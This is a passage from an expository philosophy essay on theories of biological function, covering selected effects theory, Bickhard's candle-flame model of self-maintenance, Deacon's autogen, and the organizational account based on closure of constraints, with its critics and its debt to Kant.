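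The simple eyes are not much of a problem for the selected effects theorist. Each had spread by replacing something worse, so it had a selected function before it was itself replaced. A useful mutation whose only bearer drowns before breeding is a harder case, because it helped its owner but has no history of selection.

### Useful, but not yet a function

The standard reply is that a thing can be useful for something that is not its function, as a nose is useful for holding up glasses. The founder's cup was useful in this way before it acquired its new function.

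Selection can also be explained without the word "useful". Suppose animals with the cup leave 2.2 offspring on average and animals with the flat patch 2. The cup will spread, and this explanation compares two numbers without implying that the cup is supposed to do anything. García-Valdecasas and Deacon object that even a difference in fitness makes no sense without a prior assumption about benefit. But if a machine copies smooth ball bearings more often than rough ones, the difference in copying explains why smooth ones become common, without any assumption that smoothness is good for a ball bearing.

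The charge of circularity therefore fails, but the reply has a drawback. If selection can begin without a norm, the theorist must find the norm in the history of copying alone, and the ball bearings have a history of copying too. Garson and Neander can accept this because they mean so little by "norm". The reply still doesn't explain to a critic why heart failure is bad for the animal.

In *Selection is Inescapable (Part 1)*, Hundertmark, Roloff and Bellazzi apply the reply to new mutations in general. They point out that most new traits are modified versions of old ones and inherit the old functions. The founder's cup still has the function of detecting light, because selection favoured its flat predecessors for doing so. Detecting direction is at first only a beneficial side effect, but it becomes a function if selection keeps the cup because of it. If a wholly new organ appeared from nowhere,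 it would have only "accidentally beneficial effects", and Hundertmark and colleagues find it implausible that it would be supposed to do anything.

García-Valdecasas and Deacon would say that the cup has an incidental function from the start, just as a screwdriver does when someone opens a paint tin with it. This is partly a choice of words. But a screwdriver that is too flexible to lift the lid is not defective if it still turns screws. Failing to perform an incidental function therefore does not seem to be a malfunction, and Hundertmark and colleagues have the stronger argument on this point.

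Their reply suits the cup much better than it suits Swampman's heart. The founder's parents managed without a sense of direction, so it is natural to call the cup a lucky extra. But Swampman would die within minutes if his heart stopped, so he needs it as much as anyone does, even though it arose by accident.

### What a theory without history has to supply

Hundertmark and Turner (2026), in *Moving past ahistorical theories of function and malfunctioning*, want philosophers to abandon theories that define functions without reference to the past. Hundertmark had already argued against one such theory in *Selection is Inescapable (Part 2)*, written with Roloff and Bellazzi. That theory, Dong and Piccinini's, defines a function as a regular contribution to goals such as survival and reproduction. The paper raises three problems, all of which arise because the theory relies on what parts regularly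 do in the present.

The first is the problem of widespread disease, which Neander raised in the 1980s and which Boorse's theory also faces. Suppose at least half of all lungs must work properly for breathing to count as their regular contribution. If pneumonia damages a tenth of all lungs, those lungs are malfunctioning. If it spreads to six-tenths, breathing is no longer the lungs' regular contribution, so they lose that function and none of them count as malfunctioning, even though the patients are no better.

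A healthy part can lose its function in the same way. Eyes turn light into electrical signals, but this helps an animal survive only if the rest of its body is well enough to use the signals. A widespread disease of some other organ could therefore deprive healthy eyes of their function.

The remaining problem is how regular a contribution has to be. At most one sperm in 300 million fertilizes an egg, while heart sounds help doctors far more often, so no minimum rate will include sperm and exclude heart sounds. Hundertmark and colleagues answer that selection sets the minimum. A contribution was regular enough if it outweighed the trait's disadvantages, so that selection kept the trait.

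They also propose a compromise. The "blueprint function" of a part is what it would contribute if the whole system were fully functional and in its natural environment, and past selection determines what counts as fully functional and as natural. The part itself need not have undergone selection. Calf muscles could then have the function of helping return blood to the heart, even if selection never favoured them for it. Swampman's muscles would still have no function, because nothing about him is a product of selection. Dong and Piccinini replied in *Rethinking Functions* (2024) that selection has an important role, but they kept their own definition.

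All three problems depend on counting how often parts of a given type succeed. A theory that looked only at the individual organism would avoid them. History doesn't automatically solve the problem of malfunction either, as Sullivan-Bissett (2016) accepts in *Malfunction defended*, but a historical theorist can at least appeal to the broken heart's descent.

A theory that bases function on the present has to explain how a part with no history can malfunction. Suppose the man beside the tree had a hole in the wall between the chambers of his heart, and the lightning copied that too. His double is soon out of breath, and any surgeon would want to operate. The standard for the double's heart can't come from its ancestors or from other swampmen, because there are none. It can't come from the heart's own performance either, because that is what the surgeon wants to correct. That leaves the rest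 of the living body, which needs more blood than it is getting. The theory has to find a standard in that body that still applies to the heart when the heart falls short of it, and that doesn't count every lucky benefit as a function. Christensen and Bickhard look for it in the limits within which a part must behave for the organization of the whole to survive.

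## The candle flame: functions in a process that maintains itself

Swampman needs his heart because a living body soon fails if the processes in it stop supporting one another. A candle flame also depends on its own activity, and it is much easier to take apart. Bickhard, in *The Interactivist Model*, uses it as his standard example of a process that helps to keep itself going. It works like this:

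1. Heat from the flame melts the wax at the top of the candle, and the liquid wax seeps up the wick.
2. In the wick, the heat turns the liquid into vapour, which is what burns.
3. The hot gas rises, taking waste gases with it and drawing in fresh air.
4. The burning keeps the temperature high enough to light the next vapour that arrives.

Nothing in this sequence depends on the future, since the heat that melts the wax now came from wax that burned a moment ago.

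### Lasting with help and lasting without it

Bickhard contrasts an atom, which lasts just as well in isolation, with processes far from equilibrium, which need maintaining. Often the maintenance comes from outside, as when a chemist keeps a reaction going by pumping fresh chemicals into a vat. A candle flame does some of the maintaining itself by bringing wax and oxygen to the place where they burn, though it makes neither.

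For Bickhard, a process serves a function insofar as it contributes to the stability of a system that is far from equilibrium. Drawing in air therefore serves a function for the flame. Lighting the room doesn't help keep the wax burning, so it serves no function for the flame, even though somebody lit the candle for that purpose. A flame started by lightning would have the same processes serving the same functions. Likewise, the processes in Swampman's body would serve the same functions as those in an ordinary human body.

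Christensen and Bickhard argue that serving a function in this sense makes a causal difference, since the flame goes out without the contribution. They also call it normative, because a contribution can succeed or fail. They derive the distinction between functional and dysfunctional from the physical difference between a system far from equilibrium and one at equilibrium. A flame that loses its air stops existing, unlike a ball that rolls into the other hollow of a dish.

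Functions of this kind are always relative to some system. The blood vessels of a tumour help to maintain the tumour and harm the patient, so they have a function for the tumour but not for the patient. Cummins's method also gives those vessels a function, but only relative to a capacity that an analyst has chosen to explain. On Bickhard's theory, the analyst can choose which system to look at, but not what keeps that system going.

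### A toy model of a flame

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers do not describe any real candle. Let $x$ be the strength of the flame, with 0 meaning that it is out, and suppose that it changes at the rate

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{a x^2}{1+x^2} - b x$$

The first term represents burning fed by the flame's own heat. It is tiny when the flame is weak, because a weak flame produces little vapour and draws in little air. When the flame is strong, it levels off near $a$, because the wick can deliver only so much wax. The second term represents heat loss, which a draught increases by raising $b$.

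The flame is steady when the two terms are equal. That is always true at $x = 0$. For any other steady value we can divide by $x$ and rearrange, which gives

$$b x^2 - a x + b = 0, \qquad x = \frac{a \pm \sqrt{a^2 - 4b^2}}{2b}$$

With $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, the solutions are about 0.38 and 2.62. The smaller is a threshold below which the flame dies. Above it, the flame settles at a strength of 2.62. A match has to push $x$ past 0.38 to light the candle. If a puff of air knocks the flame from 2.62 down to 0.5, the flame recovers, but if it falls to 0.3, it goes out.

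A lasting draught works differently, because it changes $b$ and so moves both values:

| Heat loss $b$ | Threshold | Steady flame |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 2.62 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1.4 | 0.69 | 1.46 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.6 | none | none |

As the draught strengthens, the flame shrinks and the threshold rises until the two meet at $b = 1.5$, where any further weakening puts the flame out. Above 1.5, the flame goes out however strong it was at the start.

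Cutting off some of the air lowers $a$ instead. With $b = 1$, the flame can last only if $a$ is at least 2. If $a$ falls from 3 to 2.5, the flame settles at a strength of 2, but if $a$ falls to 1.9, the flame goes out. So the air and wax must contribute a minimum amount, and nobody had to choose it. Christensen and Bickhard identify norms with limits like this.

The model also shows where the argument is open to attack. Extinction at $x = 0$ is an attractor, just as the steady flame is. The dish of syrup also had two attractors, and neither hollow was the right one. Here, however, the burning state needs support. If we set $a$ to zero, the flame fades, but a candle that has gone out needs nothing to keep it out. Only the burning state therefore has processes that maintain it and can succeed or fail at doing so, but it does not follow that burning is *better* than being out.

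### What a flame cannot do

A flame cannot switch to another activity to keep itself going when its wax runs out. Bickhard calls a system *recursively self-maintenant* if it can keep maintaining itself by changing what it does as conditions change. His example, taken from the psychologist Donald Campbell, is a bacterium that keeps swimming when heading towards more sugar and tumbles when heading towards less.

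In the toy model, a draught that raises $b$ to 1.6 puts the flame out. A system that could detect the draught and respond by raising $a$ to 4 would survive at a strength of 2. A candle flame tends to lower $a$ instead, since a weaker flame melts less wax. It recovers from a small puff only because its heat loss falls faster than its burning does.

Switching between activities is not enough by itself. The bacterium's switching protects the bacterium itself. Ashby's homeostat also switches, changing its own connections when a magnet swings too far, but the machine would still exist if it never found a setting that worked.

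### Autonomy, and what one process needs from another

Christensen and Bickhard call a system *autonomous* if it interacts with its surroundings to create the conditions it needs to exist. The system must be cohesive, meaning that it acts as a causally integrated whole, and it must do at least some of the work that keeps it cohesive. A rock is cohesive but does no work to stay that way, and if you break it in two, you have two smaller rocks. If you cut a living cell in two at an arbitrary point, the processes that held it together usually stop, and it falls apart into its chemicals.

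They also want to exclude the howl of a public address system, which starts when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. The howl helps to cause more howling, but the amplifier contributes almost all of what sustains it. A cell, by contrast, contains the equipment that turns energy into forms the cell can use. The flame is between the two, because it releases the energy that keeps it going but has little equipment of its own, and the wick came from the candlemaker. Bickhard counts the flame as a very simple case of autonomy, at the bottom of a scale on which all living things rank higher. Christensen and Bickhard also count species and cities as autonomous, which suggests that the definition sets fairly loose limits on what counts as a whole.

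This definition may look circular because it explains norms by contributions to autonomy, and autonomy by a system's success in generating itself. Christensen and Bickhard reply that each half describes a physical condition that can occur without the other, since rocks are cohesive without doing work and many processes do work that holds nothing together. An observer could therefore establish that a cell meets both conditions before using the word "function".

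A hypothetical system of three processes can illustrate how functions fit together. Each process can run only while the other two, and outside conditions such as temperature, stay within certain ranges. In an animal, the heart moves the fluid that supplies the cells, and the cells' chemistry powers the heart, as well as the breathing and eating that bring in what the cells use.

On this account, a dysfunction is basically an unmet requirement. When the heart stops, the cells do not get the fluid transport they need. How serious a dysfunction is depends on how many other processes rely on the one that failed. Heart failure is deadly because every process in the body relies on the cells' chemistry, whereas mild short sight directly affects only the coordination of sight and movement. Christensen and Bickhard complained that the selected effects theory could not rank failures in this way.

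The account so far explains what it is to *serve* a function, and a failed heart serves none. Bickhard explains what it is to *have* a function through what he calls functional presupposition. One process presupposes another if it cannot work, or cannot work as well, unless the other works too. Distributing oxygen presupposes that blood is circulating, and circulation presupposes that whatever is in the heart's position pumps. The heart has the function of pumping because the rest of the body depends on that part to pump.

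This gives a standard for Swampman's heart if the lightning copied a heart with a hole in it. His muscles and brain need more blood from the organ in that position than this heart supplies, so the heart can fall short of the standard and still have its function. By the same reasoning, an artificial pump in that position would have the same function.

The answer works less well in extreme cases, such as when the heart stops completely. The processes that presuppose it stop soon afterwards, and then nothing gives the dead heart a function. Christensen and Bickhard accept something like this, and take as their motto Aristotle's remark that a hand separated from the body is not a true hand. A pathologist, however, may want to say what the heart on the table failed to do. Bickhard could reply that she is describing the role it played in a body that no longer exists.

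Accidental benefits are a more awkward problem. A short-sighted man may need his glasses to find food, and his glasses need his nose to hold them up. Holding up his glasses would then seem to be a function of his nose, by the same reasoning that gives the heart its function. Bickhard acknowledges that accidental contributions to stability challenge the theory. He could say that the nose serves this function without having it, but he would then have to explain why some forms of dependence confer a function and others do not. Christensen and Bickhard allow that a part's history may help determine its function, but not that it helps explain where norms come from.

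### A process that stops before its fuel runs out

A flame uses up the wax it depends on, and nothing in it slows the burning to save wax. In the toy model, wax never runs out. But if each unit of burning used one unit of wax, a flame of strength 2.62 would use 262 units of wax in 100 units of time.

Deacon and García-Valdecasas (2023), in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, think the same defect affects all *self-organizing* processes, which form regular patterns when energy flows through them. They call these processes "terminal" because they run until some external supply or difference is exhausted. Such a process maintains its pattern only by using up the energy difference that produces it. Because the pattern comes from the flow and the materials, there is no separate "self" to preserve. The pattern also contains nothing from which the process could restart.

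Deacon's proposed solution is the *autogen*, a hypothetical molecular system that looks rather like a simple virus but needs no host. It combines two processes, and either would soon stop if left to itself:

- **Mutual catalysis.** Molecule A speeds up the production of B, and B speeds up the production of A. Both multiply faster and faster until they use up their raw materials or drift too far apart to meet.
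- **Shell formation.** Other molecules fit together into a closed shell, much as a crystal grows. This stops when too few of them are left in the surrounding fluid.

Suppose that mutual catalysis also produces shell molecules as a by-product. Catalysis then replaces the shell molecules that the growing shell uses up, so shells form best where catalysis is fastest. A shell that closes there is likely to trap some of the A and B molecules, which stops them from drifting apart and cuts them off from their raw materials before these run out. If the shell later breaks near raw materials, catalysis starts again and produces new shell molecules until a shell closes. The spilled contents may sometimes form two autogens instead of one.

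A candle that worked like this would put itself out while it still had wax, and relight when damaged. Deacon and García-Valdecasas call such a process "target-directed" because it heads for a state that preserves its ability to start again. The shell closes because of the molecules nearby at the time, not because of any later state.

The autogen is still a model. Its inventors argue that it could be built, because living things already use both kinds of process, but they have not reported making one. It also fits awkwardly with Bickhard's theory, because a closed autogen is almost inert and needs no flow of energy to last, so its stability is then more like an atom's than a flame's. Deacon and García-Valdecasas would point to what it can do when it is damaged, and a dry seed is a reasonable comparison. But this means that a system can have something to preserve even while it is doing no work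 to preserve it. The design also solves the problem of fuel only for the individual autogen, since a growing number of copies could still use up the materials around them.

### From "it lasts because of this" to "it ought to do this"

Deacon and García-Valdecasas go further and describe the autogen's target as "of intrinsic value to the system that produces it". Nothing in the chemistry obviously supports the word "value". The philosopher Peter McLaughlin had tried to justify a similar step in *What Functions Explain* (2000). As Holt (2020), in *Functional Relations Between Biological Systems*, sets out his theory, a part X of a system S has the function of doing Y only if

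1. X does Y or makes it possible,
2. Y is good for S, and
3. by being good for S, Y helps to produce or renew X.

The second condition excludes cases like a stick that floats downstream and catches on a rock. The stick creates a backwash that keeps it pinned to the rock. This effect helps explain why the stick is still there, but few people would call creating backwash its function. McLaughlin holds that nothing is good for a stick, because things can be good only for a system that reproduces itself. By this he means a system that keeps renewing its own parts, whether or not it has offspring.

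McLaughlin's argument starts from what a thing characteristically does. A knife cuts, and a sharp edge is good for cutting, but that does not make it good for the knife. A torpedo blows up, and an efficient detonator helps it do so, but it would be odd to call the detonator good for the torpedo. An organism keeps itself in existence. He concludes that in this case alone, whatever is good for the activity is good for the thing itself.

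Holt objects that the conclusion follows only if staying in existence is good for the organism, which McLaughlin assumes without argument. Biologists who called a heartbeat good for an animal would then be relying on a value judgement, not just reporting a fact about the animal's organization. She adds that organisms seem organized to die as well as to live, so their organization alone cannot show that living is good for them and dying is bad.

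The flame makes her objection harder to avoid. Its own activity constantly replaces the matter in it. If that is enough to make an animal a beneficiary, then the flame is one too, and so is a hurricane. Philosophers disagree about how far norms extend in nature. *Normativity, agency, and life* defends the view that living things as such are normative agents, while Lenny Moss asks whether the beginnings of norms might already be present in lifeless matter. Anyone who accepts that drawing in air serves a normative function for a flame must answer yes to Moss's question.

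McLaughlin's defenders can turn the claim into a definition. *What Functions Explain* comes close to this in saying that to have a good just is to be a self-reproducing system. "Good for X" would then mean only "helps X renew itself", with no hidden value. Holt considers a similar retreat, in which we claim only that the heartbeat is good for the animal's preservation, and not that preservation is good for the animal. She thinks this gives up what McLaughlin wanted, since the animal would no longer be a beneficiary.

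Bickhard seems content with the weaker claim. He says explicitly that stability is not itself normative, but only the reference point for counting a contribution as functional. Firefighters talk this way when they say a dry wind is good for a forest fire. They don't want the fire to continue or suppose that it has any welfare.

Bickhard also challenges the best-known argument against deriving norms from facts. On the usual reading of the philosopher David Hume, no conclusion about what ought to be follows from purely factual premises. As Bickhard reconstructs the argument, any new word in the conclusion must be defined using words already in use, so we can keep replacing words with their definitions until only factual ones remain. He replies that some definitions do not allow replacement. The axioms of David Hilbert's geometry fix what "point" and "line" mean by stating how points and lines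 are related, but they provide no phrase that could replace either word. If he is right, this argument against deriving norms from facts fails, but he has not thereby shown how to derive them. A critic can still ask which relations between physical processes would fix the meaning of "ought".

The weaker claim is easier to defend, and it is enough to explain malfunction. A surgeon can call a heart defective because it does not supply what the body's other processes need to continue, without proving that the body ought to continue. In this respect Christensen and Bickhard's norms are no stronger than those of the selected effects theorists, who also offer a standard of success without an obligation to meet it. But Christensen and Bickhard's standard has the advantage of depending on the animal's present condition.

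If self-maintenance were enough for a system to have functions, a candle flame would have them too. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, therefore require more. They ascribe functions only within a self-maintaining system that is also "closed" and "differentiated", which roughly means that it has distinct parts that help to maintain one another.

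## The living cell: functions as constraints that maintain one another

Unlike a candle flame, which depends on a wick and wax it did not make, a bacterium makes most of its own parts. These include enzymes, the proteins that speed up particular chemical reactions. The best-developed organizational theory of function starts from what an enzyme does to a reaction and how the cell comes to have the enzyme.

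### Constraints and timescales

An enzyme takes hold of a molecule, makes one particular change to it much easier, and lets the product go. The molecule is now different, but the enzyme is as it was before and can act on the next molecule. Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio, two theorists of biology, call such a structure a *constraint*. In their account, which *With Kant, Beyond Kant* summarizes, a constraint on a process meets two conditions:

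1. It makes a difference to the process, by steering, speeding up or limiting it.
2. It stays unchanged, in the respects that matter, over the time the process takes.

The second condition only makes sense relative to a timescale. Suppose an enzyme handles 100 molecules a second and lasts a day. It takes part in 8.64 million reactions before it breaks down, and hardly changes during any one of them. Over a week, however, the cell replaces it several times, so on that scale the enzyme is a product of the cell's chemistry. Similarly, skin holds in heat and water from hour to hour, but the body replaces its material in about a month.

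What counts as a constraint also depends on what a biologist is studying. Rider (2024), in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, gives the example of a red blood cell. The cell is a stable constraint for someone studying the chemistry inside it, but for someone studying the circulation, it is part of the flow that the arteries constrain.

One constraint depends on another if the second channels a process that produces or repairs the first. According to Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, Montévil and Mossio hold that a set of constraints has *closure* if each one depends on some other constraint in the set and enables at least one other to exist. "Closure" doesn't mean the system is sealed, since a cell still takes in food and gets rid of waste.

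### A cell with three reactions

Barandiaran describes a minimal cell that runs on three reactions:

$$A \to B + W \qquad\quad B \to C + M \qquad\quad C + F \to 2A$$

Here $F$ is food that enters, $W$ is waste that leaves, and $M$ is a membrane molecule. These molecules self-assemble into a closed membrane around everything else.

Suppose the cell starts with ten molecules of A. They become ten of B and ten of waste. The ten of B then become ten of C and ten membrane molecules, and the ten of C combine with ten of food to make twenty of A. After two more rounds there are 80 molecules of A. By then the cell has used 70 molecules of food and made 70 of waste and 70 for the membrane. If we add up the three reactions and cancel whatever appears on both sides, what remains is

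$$F \to A + M + W$$

so each molecule of food supplies the material for one extra A, one piece of membrane and one piece of waste.

The cell depends on every step. If the food runs out, the third reaction stops. The remaining A turns into B, the remaining B turns into C, and then nothing replaces the membrane molecules that decay. B also has to turn into C and M fast enough to keep the membrane in repair, and the membrane has to let in enough food to keep the cycle going, but not so much that the cell bursts.

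This loop of reactions is not yet closure among constraints. Turning A into B uses up A, so A is a raw material for the reaction, not a constraint on it. The membrane is a constraint because it holds the contents together without turning into them, but so far the cell has no other constraint for it to depend on. Barandiaran notes that closure would appear if A also sped up the second reaction, B the third and C the first. The difference is easier to see with separate enzymes. Suppose each reaction is hopelessly slow without its own enzyme, and the cell builds enzyme 1 from a little of its A, enzyme 2 from B and enzyme 3 from C.

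| Constraint | What it does | What it depends on | What it helps to maintain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme 1 | speeds up A → B + W | enzyme 3, which supplies A | enzyme 2 |
| Enzyme 2 | speeds up B → C + M | enzyme 1, which supplies B | enzyme 3 and the membrane |
| Enzyme 3 | speeds up C + F → 2A | enzyme 2, which supplies C | enzyme 1 |
| Membrane | keeps the contents together | enzyme 2, which supplies M | all three enzymes |

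Every constraint in the table now depends on another and helps to maintain another, so the set has closure. Each enzyme in this loop of constraints stays as it is while it helps to supply the material for the next, whereas the molecules in the loop of reactions turn into one another.

### Why the circle does not run backwards in time

Enzyme 1 depends on enzyme 3, which depends on enzyme 2, which depends on enzyme 1. This circle is between the kinds of enzyme listed in the table, and no individual molecule has to help bring itself into existence. A molecule of enzyme 1 at work on Monday supplies some of the B for a new molecule of enzyme 2 on Tuesday. That molecule supplies C for a new molecule of enzyme 3 on Wednesday, which supplies A for a new molecule of enzyme 1 on Thursday. Thursday's molecule therefore depends on a different, earlier molecule of enzyme 1.

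A heart lasts for years, so each beat depends on earlier beats of the same heart, which supplied its muscle with blood.

If we trace the sequence back far enough, it leads outside the cell to the parent cell, which supplied the first enzymes when it divided. Closure can therefore explain how a set of constraints lasts, but not how the first such set arose.

### Three conditions for a function

Mossio and colleagues had based a definition of function on this kind of mutual dependence in 2009. On their definition, a trait has a function if and only if

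1. it contributes to maintaining the organization of a system,
2. that organization helps to produce and maintain the trait, and
3. the system is *differentiated*, meaning that it makes distinct structures which contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

The heart meets all three. By pumping, it delivers food to the cells, takes away their waste and helps keep the body's temperature and acidity steady. The body in turn grows the heart and keeps it alive. The body also makes many other structures, such as lungs and kidneys, that do different jobs.

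The conditions also separate functions from useful resources and side effects. Oxygen helps keep an animal alive, but it fails the second condition because the animal doesn't make the oxygen it breathes. Mossio and colleagues call it useful rather than functional. The thumping of the heart fails the first condition because it ordinarily does nothing for the body.

A trait can have a function without being indispensable. Blind people survive, but a sighted person depends on her eyes for many activities, such as finding food and moving about. If her eyes fail, she has to reorganize how she does these things. Mossio and colleagues call each workable arrangement a "regime of self-maintenance". Pumping blood is necessary in every regime possible for humans, but turning light into nerve signals is necessary only in some.

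They also use regimes to deal with lucky benefits. By their conditions, holding up glasses *is* a function of the nose if its owner needs them to get about. They call it a secondary function, because it belongs to a more complex regime that includes opticians. The nose's primary function, warming and moistening air, belongs to a more basic regime. Heart sounds likewise gain a secondary function once doctors use them to keep patients alive. This is consistent, but it ranks lucky benefits below other functions instead of excluding them. Whether a benefit counts as a function does not depend on how often it occurs.

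Mossio and colleagues expect primary functions to match selected effects in most cases, since the more basic arrangement is probably also the older one. The two theories differ over a trait that no longer does what selection favoured it for. The organizational theory implies that such a trait once had a function, while the selected effects theory may imply that it still has one. They also differ over a trait that helps maintain the organism but has not undergone selection. Reproductive organs are a harder case for the organizational theory, because much of what they do does not help maintain the animal.

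### Why the heart is still there

Mossio and colleagues claim that their theory explains why a trait exists, as Wright's formula was meant to, without appealing to the animal's ancestors. If the heart stopped pumping, the animal would die and the heart would soon decay, so Wright's formula holds within one lifetime.

This explains why an animal *still* has a heart better than it explains why the animal grew one. An embryo starts to build its heart before the heart can pump, so the heart's own work cannot explain its first appearance. Alvaro Moreno and Mossio accept this limit in a passage quoted in *On the naturalisation of teleology* (García-Valdecasas, 2021), where they say that by a system's existence they mean its maintenance over time. Explaining why animals have hearts at all still requires an appeal to evolution.

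### Convection cells and hurricanes

If you heat a thin layer of liquid gently from below, heat passes through it with no visible change. Above a certain difference in temperature, the liquid organizes itself into a pattern of hexagonal cells. Billions of molecules turn together in each cell, and neighbouring cells turn in opposite directions. The molecules make up the pattern, but the pattern also determines which way each molecule turns.

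Mossio and colleagues agree that such a pattern helps to maintain itself, and in 2009 they accepted that it had closure. But they denied that its parts have functions, because it contributes to its own maintenance in only one way. It therefore has no division of labour and fails the third condition. They say the same of the candle flame, whose many different chemicals all feed a single pattern. They also give this answer to the philosopher Michael Ruse, who had used the water cycle to argue that a causal circle is not enough for functions.

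Mossio and colleagues also describe how a system without functions could come to have them. A set of identical molecules, each of which helps make more copies of itself, maintains itself in only one way, so its molecules have no functions. But some of the molecules might start to produce a different kind of molecule, which forms a membrane around the set and keeps the raw materials concentrated. The system would then make two kinds of part that help maintain it in different ways, and both would have functions. Mossio and colleagues leave open whether something lifeless could meet their conditions, though they know of no example.

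A hurricane is harder to exclude than a convection cell. Moist air flows in over the sea, rises in a ring around the eye and spreads out at the top, and a meteorologist might say that these three regions contribute to the storm in different ways. A defender of the account can answer that the regions are parts of a single flow of air, and that the storm builds no separate structure to channel it. But the ring of cloud around the eye may keep roughly the same shape for many hours while the air in it changes, much as skin keeps its shape while its cells change, so whether the ring counts as a separate structure is partly a matter of judgement.

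Later versions of the theory draw the boundary in the definition of closure. Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013), in *Emergence, Closure and Inter-level Causation in Biological Systems*, reserve the term "closure" for systems whose constraints depend on one another and can maintain themselves only together. They hold that this distinguishes organisms from other natural systems. But García-Valdecasas reports that in 2017 Mossio and Leonardo Bich were prepared, somewhat reluctantly, to consider that patterns like convection cells might also determine themselves. If defenders of the theory are unsure about such cases, the boundary is less sharp than the three conditions suggest.

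### A gas leak and a panic disorder

In 2017 Garson argued that organizational theories attribute functions to far too many things. As Rider explains, Garson reduced these theories to roughly the view that a trait's function is whatever effect helps the trait persist or multiply. He then reused Boorse's example of a gas leak that persists by knocking out any scientist who tries to seal it. His other main example is panic disorder, in which each attack makes another more likely by leaving a person more nervous and changing how her adrenal glands work. The disorder keeps itself going, but it is hard to believe that this is its function.

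Garson's short version omits most of the conditions, and the full version easily rules out the leak. The escaping gas stops people from mending the pipe, but it doesn't make or repair the pipe or produce more gas, and the leak has no distinct parts that maintain one another. Rider reports that Mossio and Moreno make the same distinction using billiard balls, which could keep colliding forever on a frictionless table. Energy cycles among the balls, but no ball makes or repairs another, so the system lacks closure.

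Panic disorder needs a different answer because it occurs in a person, and a person does meet the conditions. Rider cites Montévil and Mossio's rule that a group of constraints inside a larger closed system does not have closure of its own. Panic attacks could therefore have a function only if they helped maintain the whole person, and they don't. Rider also draws on a theory of malfunction, which holds that a system is working badly if it detects danger where there is none.

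This answer is right about most cases, but it depends heavily on what "contribute" means. Mossio and colleagues count a trait as contributing if one particular way of staying alive requires it, even if others do not, which is how eyes come to have a function. Suppose that, because of her panic attacks, someone with panic disorder works from home, shops at night and relies on a neighbour for errands. This way of life would not exist without the attacks, so they may seem to contribute to it. The defender should reply that the attacks led her to adopt these habits but supply nothing that keeps her fed or housed, whereas a sighted person's eyes provide information that she uses at every step. This difference is real, but the definition would have to specify it.

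### Closure as a model

Rider gives these replies only briefly, because counterexamples like Garson's seem to Rider to miss the point. Rider proposes that closure of constraints is a general model, a deliberately simplified picture that scientists adapt to particular cases, rather than a definition of life or function. The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that a model cannot maximize generality, realism and precision all at once, and Rider thinks closure is a model made for generality. It resembles the physicist Sadi Carnot's ideal heat engine, which helped people understand how efficient real engines could be, though it was never a plan for building one. Fitting a few odd cases is a normal drawback of a model that covers so many.

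One of Rider's examples is a model of breast tissue that Montévil and the cancer researcher Ana Soto developed with colleagues. The cells grow in a three-dimensional culture of fibres. In the model, a cell can push or pull on its neighbours, divide, move at random or die. The model has five layers of constraints, including nutrients and mechanical forces. The cells affect one another both directly and by rearranging the fibres that hold them in place. Experimenters can add or remove constraints to find out what each one does, and can push them beyond the range found in a living body.

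That is a good reason for biologists to use the idea of closure, but it doesn't answer Garson. He wants to know what makes pumping the function of a heart, and a model of tissue growth can be excellent without explaining that. Cummins's method could also use such a model, and his method doesn't need closure to say what a function is. The proposal also fits the published theory imperfectly. Mossio and colleagues stated their account in the form of a definition, using "if, and only if". Rider acknowledges that the theorists have not clearly or unanimously said that they are building models, and that Montévil and Mossio sometimes contrast their work with modelling. The proposal is best read as advice on how to use the theory.

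### Self-production and the missing beneficiary

The idea that cells produce themselves is older than talk of constraints. In the early 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term *autopoiesis*, from the Greek for self-production. A system is autopoietic if its processes continually produce the components that carry them out, within a boundary the system also makes. Barandiaran's three-reaction cell is a simple example.

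According to García-Valdecasas, Maturana and Varela called living systems purposeless machines and held that purposes belong only to an observer's description. Varela later changed his mind, and an article he wrote with Andreas Weber, published after Varela's death, attributes purposes to organisms themselves.

García-Valdecasas argues that self-production cannot support this later view. He imagines three kinds of molecule, where A speeds up the production of B, B that of C, and C that of A, so that together they keep regenerating the set. They have no boundary, but a theory that puts organization above materials will struggle to explain why a boundary should be essential. Yet nothing in the set benefits, because the reactions produce new molecules rather than preserving the old ones, and "the set" is only our name for the collection.

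He thinks closure of constraints has the same defect. It describes parts that keep one another going but does not identify an individual for whose sake they do so. He argues that without a beneficiary there is no norm, because nothing can be better or worse off. In his view the theory offers only a conditional explanation, in which one thing is necessary for another. Hearts are necessary for delivering oxygen, but they are also necessary for heart attacks, which are not their function.

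The heart attack example does not weaken the theory much. The theory requires an effect to help maintain its own cause, which is more than a bare necessary condition. A heart attack does nothing to maintain the heart or the body, so it fails the first of the three conditions.

García-Valdecasas has a better point when he asks whether mutual dependence is enough to make one individual. Suppose two of the cells in the table sit in separate dishes. Each of their eight constraints depends on another of the eight and helps to maintain another, so the two cells together meet the condition for closure, taken literally. By Montévil and Mossio's rule about larger systems, neither cell would then have closure by itself. The theorist can easily repair this by requiring that any constraint in the set be reachable from any other by following the dependences. Each cell meets this requirement by itself,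 but the two together do not.

García-Valdecasas wants something stronger, a further constraint that holds the others together and resists their separation. He finds it in Deacon's autogen, a hypothetical particle in which catalysis and a growing shell keep each other from running to exhaustion. The whole particle is then the beneficiary, and its parts are for keeping it intact. But if the autogen is a beneficiary because its parts work together to keep it whole, the cell in the table seems to be one too. Unlike closure alone, his theory explains how a process can avoid using up its own supplies. The two theories seem to face the same problem about value, because Holt's objection to McLaughlin applies to both. García-Valdecasas anticipates the complaint that his theory assumes benefit from the start.

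### The debt to Kant

Organizational theorists often present their work as a scientific version of Kant's idea of a natural purpose. In 2013, Mossio and colleagues quoted his description of a thing whose parts produce one another and so produce a whole. They traced the idea from Kant to twentieth-century theorists such as Robert Rosen, Varela and Tibor Gánti. Yet Kant denied that science could explain purpose in nature, and philosophers have recently asked how a theory can adopt his description but reach the opposite conclusion.

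*With Kant, Beyond Kant* finds two requirements in Kant's idea of a natural purpose. The parts must produce and shape one another, and each part must be possible only through its relation to the whole. The second requirement comes from Kant's thinking about artifacts, such as a watch, whose maker plans the whole before making the parts. An organism has no such maker, but Kant thought we could make sense of its growth only by judging it *as if* an idea of the whole guided the parts. On this interpretation, that is why purpose and mechanism seemed to him to conflict.

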